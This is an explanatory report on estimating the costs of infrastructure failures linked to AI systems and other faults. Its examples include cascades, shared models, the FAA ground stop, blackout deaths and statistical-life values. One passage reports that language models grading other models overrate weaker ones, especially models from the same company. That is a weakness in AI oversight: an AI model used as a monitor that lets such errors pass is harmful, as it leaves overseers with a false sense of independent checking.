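The average total is 2 when σ is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 10 when it is 0.9. As σ approaches 1, small changes in it have very large effects on the total. If each system is linked to four others and a failure has a 20% chance of spreading along each link, σ is 0.8. Adding a similar fifth link raises σ to 1, where the formula no longer gives a finite average. A real cascade still ends when somebody interrupts it or there are no more systems for it to reach.

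AI may link systems in ways that the operator's maps of cables and pipes do not show. Besides shared models and suppliers, Thapa and colleagues point to automation that acts in several places at once. Sharma and Pursiainen add that electricity and communications often act as hubs through which failures escalate. Using the same σ for every system will therefore understate the damage from a failure that starts at a hub.

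A shared fault makes a cascade worse by starting it in several places. If σ is 0.8 and the fault first causes ten failures instead of one, the average total is 50 instead of 5, provided the ten chains do not overlap. If some chains reach the same systems, the total will be lower.

An operator can estimate σ from its own records by grouping failures into chains. If 60 failures formed 50 chains, the average chain had 1.2 failures, and σ is 1 − 50/60, or about 0.17. Rare, very long chains can account for much of the average, so the estimate will be too low if the log happens to contain none.

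We can learn only a little about how failures spread from a single event like the one in Virginia. The second wave was 37% as large as the first. If every later wave had been 37% as large as the one before, a third would have removed about 400 megawatts of demand and the total would have reached about 4,700. Instead, automatic equipment and operators brought the voltage down, and the cascade stopped. The 37% is also uncertain, because Dominion, the local utility, timed the second wave at 07:57:40, but PJM's chart shows the whole drop in demand almost a minute earlier.

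### When staff can no longer take over

At a single utility, the expected cost can also rise faster than use if staff gradually lose the ability to work without the system. Suppose a utility uses an AI forecast one day in five, and its engineers make the forecast themselves on the other days. Events trigger a fault 0.002 times a year, the engineers miss one failure in ten, and an uncaught failure costs $16 million, so the expected cost is $3,200 a year. If the utility starts using the system every day, the trigger rate rises to 0.01 a year. After several years without practice, the engineers might miss half the failures. The expected cost would then be $80,000 a year, 25 times as much for five times the use.

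The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than for the others. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that people working with AI in infrastructure need simulator training, exercises and experience. They also warn that stress and information overload impair judgement in a crisis, which is when an AI system is most likely to face conditions outside its training. Thapa and colleagues list automation bias (the tendency to accept what a machine recommends) and unsafe handovers of control among the ways people can lose effective authority. Both papers make a reasonable case, but neither measures how quickly operators lose their skills, so the increase from missing one failure in ten to missing one in two is an assumption.

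A utility can replace that assumption with its own measurements. On some days, engineers could make the forecast without seeing the system's answer, and the utility could record the size of their errors and how long the work took. These tests should include simulated storms and cold nights. If the results get worse each year, the estimate should use a rising m, the share of failures that the fallback misses.

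Some operators may want to replace the human check with a second AI model. Kim and colleagues tested a related setup, in which language models marked other models' answers. They systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. A second model can still catch some errors, but an analyst who treats it as an independent check will set m too low.

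A fallback that works can also pass the cost to somebody else. In Virginia, backup power kept the data centres running, so their owners could count the event as a success. But other companies' power stations had to reduce output at short notice, and the grid operator had to lower the voltage.

### When sharing one system is cheaper

There are also good arguments for infrastructure operators sharing AI systems. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against a quick analogy with farming, where planting a single crop increases the risk that the whole harvest fails. They find that combining information favours using several algorithms if the shared algorithm is no better than each of the alternatives, but that the conclusion can change if it is much better.

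In the joint-failure example, with an exponent of 1.5, 100 independent systems cost about $14 million a year and a shared system costs $100 million. To cost the same, the shared system would have to fail about one-seventh as often, or once in roughly 730 years instead of once in 100. With an exponent of 1.2, it would have to fail a little less than half as often.

Using more suppliers also costs money, because each extra one needs its own contract, tests and staff training. If this adds $1 million a year for each of the 100 utilities, they spend $100 million to avoid an expected loss of about $86 million. They may not avoid all of that loss, because models from different suppliers share some of their errors.

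Evidence also accumulates more slowly when utilities use several models. A hundred utilities that run one unchanged model need three years to collect the 300 failure-free years of operation that would support the base case's trigger rate. If they split equally among ten models, collecting the same evidence for each model takes 30 years, and a fault in any of them will probably stay hidden for longer.

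One rule can sometimes correct a shared weakness, and grid operators are now trying this approach for data centres. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) sets out PJM's proposal that large data centres should keep drawing power through minor disturbances. After a deeper dip, they would have to return to more than 90% of their earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to federal regulators in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). PJM wanted its rules to reduce the risk of another event like the one in July, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

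Such a rule takes time to reach every site. According to POWER Magazine's commentary, some changes should need only new settings and others should take several years, while some existing equipment cannot meet the requirement at all. Egan and Choi note that the equivalent rule in Texas exempts data centres that were running or had approval to connect by 14 November 2025. If a common rule sets the wrong limits, every site that follows them will also have the same weakness.

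An estimate should therefore count the benefit only for the systems the fix will reach. Suppose the fix removes the shared fault at 40 of the 100 utilities, and the other 60 still fail together once in 100 years. With an exponent of 1.5, the expected cost from the shared fault falls from $100 million to about $46 million a year. The fix removes more than half of the cost while covering only 40% of the utilities, because it also makes the remaining joint failure smaller.

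## Counting the financial losses

After a large failure, several estimates of its cost often appear within days, and they may count different people's losses. An analyst who needs a value for C, the cost of an uncaught failure, has to check whose losses each estimate counts before adding any of them together. The ground stop of 13 November 2026, when the US government halted flight departures nationwide for more than four hours, is a useful practice case. Officials found no evidence of a cyberattack or of AI involvement, according to NDTV Profit (2026), so this was an ordinary infrastructure failure. The same methods apply to AI failures, because a stranded passenger's losses don't depend on whether a router or an AI model was at fault.

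### A router installation in Arkansas

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directs US air traffic over a communications network that its contractor, L3Harris, is converting from copper lines to optical fibre. According to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), an L3Harris technician tried to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and failed. At the next attempt, on 13 November, a fault in the main fibre line kept the technician from configuring the router properly. Unaware of the fault, he forced the change through, which flooded a backup copper line with signals.

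The flood overwhelmed older routers and made radar and radio unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told Congress that the incident had revealed "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design, according to *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, an Associated Press report published by WSVN. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new one, believes it worked as the installer had configured it. Technicians had installed the same devices at least 68 times before without trouble. By the 3/n rule, that record rules out only failure rates above about 4% per installation.

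The ground stop lasted from about 15:54 to 20:15 Eastern time (Ryan, 2026, *Ground Stop Could Cost Airlines $345 Million*), but it left planes and crews in the wrong places. Airlines cancelled about 9,200 flights on the Friday and more than 6,150 on the Saturday (NDTV Profit), and more than 2,300 on the Sunday (The Korea Times, 2026, *US air travel largely back to normal as funding fight brews*). Almost half of the cancellations came after the Friday, so the length of the original failure is a poor guide to its cost, as it was in the AWS outage.

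Even the number of cancelled flights is uncertain. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* gives 12,462 for the Friday but also cites a count of 9,132 from the tracking site FlightAware. It also notes that the ground stop did not directly cause every cancellation. Multiplying a cost per flight by the first figure gives a total 36% higher than using the second.

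### Four estimates of one event

The brokerage Bernstein estimated that the ground stop would cost American, Delta, United and Southwest a combined $345 million before tax. The Business Times' *Top four US airlines could face US$345 million hit* reports that Bernstein saw an 80% chance of the true figure falling between about $270 million and $430 million.

The investment firm Raymond James projected that nine US and Canadian airlines would together lose more than $1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg. This is higher than Bernstein's estimate only partly because it covers more airlines. Raymond James's ranges for American, Delta and United alone add up to between $318 million and $827 million, while Bernstein's range for the same three plus Southwest stops at $430 million, so the two firms must have assumed quite different losses per airline. The total of more than $1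 billion may also come from the top of Raymond James's range, since the upper figures for those three airlines already account for $827 million of it.

Raymond James expected Delta to lose between $94 million and $244 million, which can be roughly checked against Delta's own accounts. Delta put its loss from the 43-day government shutdown of 2025 at $200 million, according to The Independent's *Longest US government shutdown cost Delta Air Lines $200 million*. A similar loss from one long weekend is possible, because airlines cancelled nearly twice as many flights over that weekend as they did under the flight limits the FAA imposed during the shutdown. But much of the shutdown loss came from people who put off booking, so the comparison doesn't show which firm's estimate is closer.

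Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated that the ground stop cost passengers more than $1.9 billion, not counting airlines' losses. *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion* (Mathews, 2026) breaks down the total. Passengers whom airlines rebooked after a cancellation lost $1.3 billion in time, hotels, meals and ground transport. Those who gave up their trips lost at least $240 million, and those on delayed flights lost $378 million. Anderson compared delays and cancellations with their usual daily numbers to exclude disruption that would have happened anyway.

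Such an estimate depends mostly on the value assigned to an hour of a passenger's time. According to Richmond Fed research, official US guidance from 2016 led to a value of $47 per hour of delay. That value is based on national median wages that are now nearly a decade old, and air travellers tend to earn more than average. *Air Traffic Control Delays in the US* (2026), a study by the airlines' trade body IATA, uses an FAA value of $63.95 in 2025 prices. If two million passengers each lost nine hours (an invented figure), their time would be worth $846 million at the lower rate and about $1,151 million at the higher one. The difference of $305 million is nearly as large as Bernstein's whole estimate for four airlines.

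The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said the economic impact would be in the "billions of dollars". He gave no breakdown, and he was asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control at the time, so his figure adds little evidence to the other three.

### Which figures can be added

Bernstein and Raymond James estimated largely the same losses, so an analyst should use one figure or show both, but not add them together. Either figure can be added to Anderson's estimate, because airlines and passengers are different groups, once the analyst has checked for money that moved between them.

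Refunds create the main risk of double counting. US rules entitle passengers to a full refund if an airline cancels their flight and they choose not to travel (Los Angeles Times, *Thousands of flights affected by FAA ground stop*, 2026). Suppose a passenger paid $300 for a trip that was worth $300 to her, and the airline saves $50 by not carrying her. After the refund she has lost nothing and the airline has lost $250, so the loss to society is $250. An analyst who counts $300 for the abandoned trip and then adds the airline's $250 would get $550, more than twice the true loss. If the trip had been worth $500 to her, she would have lost $200 even after the refund, and the loss to society would be $450.

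Anderson says that it counted only costs that passengers fully bear, which should exclude refunded fares. But it also valued each abandoned trip at what the trip would have cost to take. If that cost includes fares that airlines gave back, some of the $240 million appears a second time in the airlines' lost earnings. Removing all of it gives a cautious lower total:

| | Lower total | Higher total |
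|---|---|---|
| Airlines | $345 million (Bernstein, four airlines) | $1,000 million (Raymond James, nine airlines) |
| Passengers (Anderson) | $1,900 million | $1,900 million |
| Less fares that may be counted twice | −$240 million | none |
| Total | about $2.0 billion | about $2.9 billion |

Neither total is a firm limit, because both leave out losses to airports, freight customers and employers whose staff did not arrive. The lower total also covers only the four largest airlines.

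The analyst should count each hotel bill once, whoever ends up paying it. Airlines did not have to pay for rooms or meals, because the cause was outside their control. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why you should never cancel your own flight* adds that rules in force since October explicitly put failures of government systems in that category. Some passengers could claim the money back from travel insurance or a credit card, according to NerdWallet's *Hit by the FAA Ground Stop?* (2026). A successful claim moves the loss to the insurer without reducing it. The bill still slightly overstates society's loss, because part of it is extra profit for the hotel.

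### Repairs, replacements and lawsuits

The cost of repair includes staff time, new parts and the loss of any service the operator has to suspend while it looks for the same fault elsewhere. After the ground stop, the FAA turned off the function involved on more than 60 other routers and suspended further installations, according to Travel Noire (2026). The estimate should include the cost of both measures and of any delay they cause to the rest of the conversion.

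Money that an operator would have spent anyway is not a cost of the failure, so the $50 billion that Duffy requested does not belong in the count of losses. The administration had sought $30 billion days before the ground stop, and Bedford told Congress that most of the additional money would replace and upgrade ageing buildings such as control towers. If a failure only makes an operator replace equipment sooner, the cost is what the operator loses by spending early. Suppose a utility replaces a $10 million control system five years ahead of schedule, and its money could otherwise earn 5% a year. If it had kept to the schedule, $7.8 million set aside today would have grown to $10 million by the replacement date, so the failure cost the utility about $2.2 million.

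Legal costs include both real costs to society and transfers of money. Duffy asked for an independent investigation of how L3Harris manages the network and an audit of the FAA's oversight. The time that investigators and lawyers spend on such work is a real cost. Fines and damages, including any that CrowdStrike might pay Delta for the 2024 outage, are transfers.

A fall in a company's share price should not go into the sum either. L3Harris's shares were down about 2.3% on the Monday after the ground stop. That fall presumably reflected the penalties and lost future contracts that investors thought the company might face, so adding it to an estimate of those costs would count them twice.

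### How much falls on other people

In the two totals above, passengers bear between 66% and 83% of the loss and airlines bear the rest. IATA found almost the reverse for US air traffic control delays between 2015 and 2025, with airlines bearing 84% of $10.9 billion and passengers 16%. The difference probably comes mostly from the kind of event. IATA studied delays averaging 33 minutes and left out passengers' knock-on delays, while the ground stop cancelled thousands of flights and kept people away from home overnight. An analyst should therefore avoid applying the split from one kind of failure to another.

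Neither the airlines nor the passengers run the network. If the FAA and L3Harris spent $5 million on their response (an invented figure), they would bear 0.2% of a $2.5 billion loss. Suppliers of AI models may be in a similar position, because software suppliers often limit by contract what they owe their customers and rarely promise anything to their customers' customers. An estimate that covers only the operator's or the supplier's losses can therefore be several hundred times too small for a regulator's purposes.

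### What a business loses in an interruption

Accountants and insurers have a standard way to measure what an interruption costs one business:

loss = lost revenue − costs saved + extra costs

Suppose a bank's fraud model wrongly blocks card payments for a day, and a supermarket that normally takes $500,000 takes only $200,000. It loses $300,000 in revenue but still has the unsold goods, which cost it $210,000. It also pays $10,000 in overtime, so its loss so far is $300,000 − $210,000 + $10,000 = $100,000. The next day, customers who had waited spend $200,000 more than usual, which adds $60,000 in profit. The final loss is $40,000, although a newspaper could accurately report $300,000 in lost sales.

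Society's loss might be smaller or larger than $40,000. Shoppers who paid cash at another store gave that store the profit, which is a transfer between the two businesses. But other shoppers may have wasted an hour or gone without medicine, and none of that appears in the supermarket's accounts.

An analyst who starts from an average rate can easily forget to subtract the costs that a failure saves. Airlines for America's *Data & Statistics* puts the average cost of operating an airliner in 2024 at $100.76 a minute, including $33.06 for fuel. A plane parked at a gate burns very little fuel, so applying the full rate to a delay at the gate would overstate the airline's cost by nearly half, even if all the other costs continued as normal.

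The method works best for a short interruption at one business, because last month's sales are then a good guide to what the business would have sold. If the interruption lasts six weeks, the comparison is much less certain, and some customers may have left for good. Normal sales are also a poor baseline when a whole region loses power, because a shop with its own generator could have sold far more than usual.

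Insurance payments usually understate the loss, because many policies pay nothing for the first several hours of an interruption and cap the total after that. A policy with an eight-hour waiting period would have paid nothing for a stoppage as short as the ground stop, unless it also covered the days of recovery.

### The value of lost load

For electricity, analysts can estimate customers' losses by multiplying the energy not supplied by the value of lost load, which is the estimated cost to customers of each unit not supplied. They then don't need to go through every customer's accounts.

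The value usually comes from surveys. Researchers ask households to choose between outages that differ in length, time of day, time of year and compensation, then use the choices to estimate how much money people would accept for an outage. If a household would accept $12 to lose power for an hour in which it would have used 1.5 kilowatt-hours, it values the electricity at $8 a kilowatt-hour, or $8,000 a megawatt-hour. Businesses can instead estimate the output they would lose. If households use 60% of the electricity and value it at $8,000 a megawatt-hour, and businesses use 40% and value it at $38,000, the weighted average is $20,000 a megawatt-hour.

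The British government and the energy regulator Ofgem commissioned a survey from the consultancy London Economics that asked how much money people would accept for enduring a power outage. The 2013 estimate was £16,940 per megawatt-hour for households and small businesses at peak times on winter weekdays, which officials rounded to £17,000 when they set a reliability standard for the electricity supply. In 2024 the consultancy Brattle Group put the value for Texas at about $35,000 per megawatt-hour in a study for the state's grid operator. The answers depend heavily on the question. When London Economics asked what people would pay to avoid an outage, the amounts were much lower.

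The base case's figure of $16 million for an uncaught failure could come from a calculation like this. If a bad demand forecast leaves customers short of 400 megawatts for two hours, they go without 800 megawatt-hours:

800 × $20,000 = $16 million

The $20,000 figure already includes business customers' lost output, so adding their interruption losses would count them twice. It usually excludes deaths, which need a separate calculation.

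If the same outage lasted three days, the formula would give $576 million, but that estimate would be much less reliable. Most people who answer these surveys have never been without power for three days, so they imagine an evening by candlelight, with the shops open and the telephones working. In a long outage, the cost per hour can fall as people adapt, then rise steeply when food spoils and standby generators run out of fuel. In a widespread outage, people cannot drive to a relative's house for a hot meal because that house has no power either.

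### The Interruption Cost Estimate calculator

The Interruption Cost Estimate (ICE) Calculator, which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory developed with funding from the US Department of Energy, takes the length of an outage into account. Its statistical model combines the results of many customer surveys by US utilities. The user enters a location, the numbers of homes and businesses, and how often and for how long the power fails, and the calculator estimates the cost for each group of customers.

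In the laboratory's 2015 update of the underlying figures, a one-hour outage cost a typical household about $5 and a 16-hour outage about $32. For a small business, the costs were about $650 and $9,100. The longer outage therefore cost the household about six times as much and the small business about 14 times as much. A single value per megawatt-hour cannot reproduce both patterns, so the calculator is the better choice when an analyst knows who the customers are.

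The laboratory advises against using the calculator for outages of more than 24 hours, because the surveys contain too little evidence about them. The calculator also estimates losses only for customers without power. It leaves out the losses of a factory that still has power but has to stop because its supplier has none.

### Losses in connected industries

Input-output models estimate some of those further losses. They use national tables that record how much each industry buys from every other. Suppose, with invented figures, that travellers buy $100 million less air travel. For every dollar of sales, airlines spend 20 cents with their suppliers, while suppliers spend 30 cents with one another and 10 cents on air travel. If a is the airlines' total lost sales and s is the suppliers', in millions of dollars, then:

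a = 100 + 0.1s

s = 0.2a + 0.3s

The solution is a = 102.9 and s = 29.4, so lost sales total about $132 million. With many industries, the same calculation is x = (I − A)⁻¹ f, where x lists each industry's total lost sales, I is the identity matrix (the matrix equivalent of the number 1), A is the table of purchases per dollar, and f lists the sales lost to final customers.

The $132 million is not the loss to society, because it counts the same product more than once. The price of an airline meal appears in the caterer's sales and again in the price of the ticket. The better measure is value added, the part of sales left for wages, profits and taxes after paying suppliers. It is 80 cents in the dollar for the airlines and 60 cents for the suppliers:

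0.8 × 102.9 + 0.6 × 29.4 = 100

The lost income is therefore the $100 million that travellers stopped spending. The model divides this loss among industries but does not add to it. The U.S. Travel Association (2026), the travel industry's trade body, measured the effects of the 2025 shutdown in direct, indirect and induced business sales, where "induced" refers to spending by workers whose incomes fell. Total sales are a legitimate measure of activity, but treating them as a cost would count some losses twice, including the airline meal.

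This kind of model also traces losses back to suppliers, but an infrastructure failure mostly harms customers. A factory may spend only 1% of its revenue on electricity and still produce nothing without it, so spending is a poor measure of dependence. The model tends to overstate losses from short outages, because firms use up stocks and make up lost production later. In long outages, firms find other suppliers, which the model ignores, but they can also run out of a part that nobody else makes. Such shortages are more likely when an outage is widespread, because alternative suppliers may have stopped too.

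An older study gives a rough idea of these further losses. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee put the cost of domestic air traffic delays in 2007 at up to $41 billion, of which airlines bore $19 billion and passengers up to $12 billion. That leaves about $10 billion for other industries, or about a third of the direct losses. The same proportion would raise the ground stop's total to between $2.6 billion and $3.8 billion. This is little more than a guess, because a year of ordinary delays may affect other industries differently from one weekend of severe disruption.

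### When the service keeps running

Most of these tools estimate the cost of a service interruption, but an AI system with a latent fault may keep running and perform poorly. If a demand forecast is 500 megawatts too low for three hours, the utility may be able to avoid an outage by buying reserve power. If that power costs $300 per megawatt-hour more than usual, the error costs 500 × 3 × $300 = $450,000. An estimate based on the value of lost load would be zero, because every customer received electricity.

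The cost also depends on how soon somebody notices the error. Suppose a fraud model wrongly blocks 2% of a million payments a day for 30 days, or 600,000 payments. Nine customers in ten succeed on a second attempt and lose five minutes each, which at $20 an hour comes to $900,000. The other 60,000 give up a purchase and lose $15 each, for another $900,000. The total is $1.8 million, compared with $60,000 if the bank had noticed on the first day. For a fault like this, the analyst needs to know how quickly the operator would detect a small change in the model's output. The operator can test this by deliberately introducing such a change.

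## Counting deaths and injuries

The value of lost load and business interruption losses normally exclude deaths, so an analyst has to estimate deaths separately and then decide whether to assign them a monetary value. Researchers can examine individual deaths and attribute some of them to the failure, or compare total deaths with the number expected without the failure. The two methods can produce estimates that differ by a factor of more than ten.

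### Attributed deaths and excess deaths

Official counts of deaths from blackouts are often too low because they tend to miss deaths that aren't obviously connected to the power cut. If a family runs a generator indoors during a blackout and dies of carbon monoxide poisoning, a coroner can easily make the connection. But if a man with heart disease climbs 14 flights of stairs because the lift has stopped, and dies that evening, his death certificate will probably record an ordinary heart attack.

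The alternative is a subtraction:

excess deaths = actual deaths − expected deaths

This count includes the man on the stairs even if nobody has identified him. The expected number of deaths is hard to estimate because deaths also vary with the season, the weather and chance.

### New York in the 2003 blackout

New York City's health department attributed six deaths to the 2003 blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide, according to Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage*. Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights out*, put the number at about 90. They fitted a model to the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005 that allowed for weather, day of the week, season and long-term trends. In simplified form:

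log(average deaths on a given day) = usual pattern for such a day + β × blackout

Here "blackout" is 1 on 14 and 15 August 2003 and 0 on every other day, so e^β is the factor by which the blackout multiplied the usual number of deaths. It was about 1.28, a rise of 28%. If that rise amounted to 90 deaths, the city would normally have had about 320 deaths over the two days and instead had about 410.

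Anderson and Bell found that accidental deaths rose by 122% (95% confidence interval 28% to 287%) and other deaths by 25% (12% to 41%). Fox News breaks the extra deaths down into 12 from accidents and 78 from illness, including 38 from heart and circulatory conditions. If the errors in the two groups are independent, applying the intervals to those numbers gives a total of roughly 47 to 140 extra deaths. The low end is almost eight times the official count.

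The extra deaths from illness have plausible causes. Ambulances were slower, pharmacies closed, home medical equipment stopped, and many people in tall buildings had no running water. But the model does not test these explanations, and any other harmful event on those two days would also have raised its estimate.

### Spain in the 2025 blackout

A blackout across Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 lasted about ten hours. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used a model trained on deaths from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. It estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days (95% interval 28 to 300), compared with seven in the official count. For Portugal it estimated six (95% interval −65 to 73), so the data fit both a small rise and a small fall in deaths.

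*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) gave a similar earlier estimate of 147 excess deaths in Spain, but its interval included zero (−35 to 330). The uncertainty is large because 147 deaths were only 4.2% of the expected total, which must have been about 3,500. Chance alone typically makes a count of that size vary by its square root, about 59. Even a perfect model would therefore leave a margin of about 116 deaths either way.

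The percentages are hard to transfer to other places. In a 2012 Simply Statistics blog post, *The power of power*, a biostatistician applied New York's 28% to a three-day power cut in Baltimore, where about 17 people died on a normal summer day. He got 14 excess deaths but called the assumption "a BIG if". Spain's 4.2% would give about two.

The excess death tolls of the two blackouts are closer when divided by the time people spent without power. About 8 million New Yorkers lost power for roughly a day, or about 0.5 excess deaths per million person-hours. In Spain, about 45 million people lost power for ten hours, and the rate was about 0.4. The similarity may be partly luck, given how wide the intervals are, but these rates are a starting point for an estimate.

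Suppose the outage in the base case leaves 300,000 people without power for two hours, or 600,000 person-hours. At 0.4 deaths per million person-hours, the expected number of deaths is 0.24. This estimate is probably too high for a mild evening, because many medical devices have batteries that last two hours, and may be too low for a night of −17°C.

### The Optus emergency-call outage

Analysts cannot use excess mortality to detect a failure that kills two people, because in a region with 100 deaths a day, chance alone can easily move the daily total by 20. They have to judge whether the failure caused each death, which can be very uncertain, as it was after Australia's emergency number, Triple Zero, failed in September 2025.

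Soon after midnight on 18 September, the telephone company Optus and its contractor Nokia began a routine firewall upgrade. RNZ (2025) reports that Optus gave Nokia incorrect instructions, and that Nokia chose a procedure that shut down key equipment without redirecting calls. Optus commissioned an independent review by Kerry Schott, which identified at least ten mistakes. Three Nokia engineers had reviewed the procedure beforehand, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025).

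The outage lasted almost 14 hours, and for about 13 of them Optus and Nokia did not know that emergency calls were failing. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports the review's finding that staff gave the early alerts only cursory attention. According to Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, Optus told the government that afternoon that the problem was over and had affected up to ten calls. The review found that about 75% of more than 600 calls, or more than 450, had failed.

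The count of deaths also changed. Early reports linked four deaths to the outage, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. Chisholm, a senior official, told the Senate there were three. By December the figure was two, both related to emergency calls that did not connect, according to Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025). A review of a telephone network can establish that a call failed, but not whether an ambulance would have saved the caller. The outage may therefore have caused fewer than the two deaths linked to it, or more if some failed calls preceded deaths that nobody linked to the outage.

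In July 2026 the communications regulator, ACMA, took Optus Mobile to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its duties to connect and carry emergency calls (ACMA, 2026). The maximum penalty exceeds A$250 million, according to Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026). That figure depends on the number of breaches, so it does not measure the value of the lives lost. A Senate inquiry later urged the government to consider taking control of the Triple Zero emergency line from Telstra, which runs it (The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*).

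A separate death that month involved a handset fault. On 24 September a Samsung phone without a necessary software update failed to reach Triple Zero over Vodafone's network. Because such a phone could still make ordinary calls, its owner could have used it every day for years without discovering the fault. Parker (2026), in the opinion piece *Australia's 000 failures*, notes that the public did not learn of the death until December.

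### Hospitals and the CrowdStrike update

Even a failure that disrupts hundreds of hospitals may leave no usable count of deaths. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses scans of US hospitals' internet-connected systems. The team was already running these scans every few hours to detect cyberattacks when the faulty update arrived in July 2024. The scans detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that stopped responding, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitors, medical imaging and access to patient records. More than half of the 1,098 were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days.

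Tully and colleagues measured whether hospital computer systems responded from outside. A system that stops responding has probably failed, but they could not rule out that staff inside the hospital could still use it. They had no data on patients, so they did not count delayed treatments, injuries or deaths, and they note that general evidence on how such downtime affects patients is lacking. Their data also came largely from hospitals that use one brand of records software, so the 34% may not apply to the whole country.

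A hypothetical example shows how both methods could miss such harm. Suppose each of the 759 hospitals treated 20 urgent patients late, and the delay raised their risk of death from 2% to 2.2%. Among these 15,180 patients, about 334 would die instead of 304. No doctor could tell which 30 deaths the outage had caused, and 30 extra deaths would not stand out among the more than 8,000 that occur in the United States on an ordinary day.

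### Deaths involving AI systems

None of these outages began with an error by an AI model. The best-documented death from an AI failure in transport is probably that of Elaine Herzberg, who was struck by an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, who was there to take over if the software failed, was looking at her phone, and the board named her inattention as the probable cause.

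Investigators could reconstruct that crash because it involved one car and one victim, and there was a detailed log. To attribute a death to an AI error in a power or hospital network, they would have to show that the model was wrong and that the victim would otherwise have lived. A lack of confirmed deaths would therefore be weak evidence that none had occurred.

### The value of a statistical life

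Governments include deaths in a monetary total by using the value of a statistical life, the sum they assign to a reduction in risk that prevents one death on average. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, and that total is the value of a statistical life. It does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person or accept in exchange for dying.

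Much of the evidence comes from wages. If a job with an extra one-in-25,000 yearly risk of death pays $568 more than a similar safer job, workers are accepting $568 × 25,000 = $14.2 million per expected death. Researchers have to separate the effect of danger on pay from the effects of skill, location and unpleasant work, which is difficult. In other studies, researchers ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reduction Benefits of Federal Regulations* (2025) recommends using both kinds of evidence.

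The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in an update effective from March 2026, also sets the value at $14.2 million, in 2025 prices. The value was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and real incomes.

Other US agencies changed their practice in 2026. In January the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone (Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026)). It argued that such values conveyed more certainty than the evidence justified, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026). The economist Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's valuation method, told Carrier Management (2026) that abandoning such measures would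 undermine the rationale for all health and safety regulation. In February the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its 2024 guidance, which valued children's lives at twice those of adults.

### The 2003 deaths in money

Multiplying New York's deaths by $14.2 million gives:

| Estimate for New York City | Deaths | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Official count | 6 | $85 million |
| Low end of the approximate range | 47 | $670 million |
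| Anderson and Bell's estimate | 90 | $1.28 billion |
| High end of the approximate range | 140 | $1.99 billion |

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reported US financial losses of $4 billion to $10 billion. Prices have risen by about three-quarters since 2003, so those losses are roughly $7 billion to $17.5 billion in 2025 prices. Including New York's 90 deaths would raise that total by between 7% and 18%.

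This comparison understates the importance of deaths because it counts deaths only in New York but financial losses across the whole country. Roughly four-fifths of the Americans who lost power lived outside the city. If they had the same rate of excess deaths as New Yorkers, the total would be about 450 deaths, valued at $6.4 billion, which is nearly as much as the low estimate of the financial cost. This is only a rough guess, since fewer people elsewhere depended on lifts and subways.

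### Objections to the valuation

Willingness to pay depends on income, so applying it strictly would value a rich person's life above a poor person's. Agencies avoid this within a country by using one average for everyone. That average still reflects what people can afford, so a poorer country's figure would be lower for the same risk. The White House's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis went further and proposed giving more weight to gains and losses of people on low incomes. In *Circular A-4 peer review comments and guidance for future revisions*, Viscusi considered those weights the most problematic part of the guidance because they moved the analysis away from a test of efficiency. President Trump has since rescinded the guidance.

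The standard figure is based on the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs, such as construction, which they may have some choice about accepting. People may reasonably want more protection from risks that others impose on them, such as the risk to a patient on a ventilator if a utility's forecasting model fails. The figure doesn't include any such preference.

The victims' age and health can change the result more than either of these. Some analysts value the years of life lost instead of counting each death equally. If $14.2 million corresponds to 40 remaining years, each year is worth $355,000. If New York's 90 victims would have lived ten more years on average, their deaths are valued at about $320 million instead of $1.28 billion. Critics object that this treats old people as worth less, and that a 75-year-old may well pay as much as a 35-year-old to avoid the same risk.

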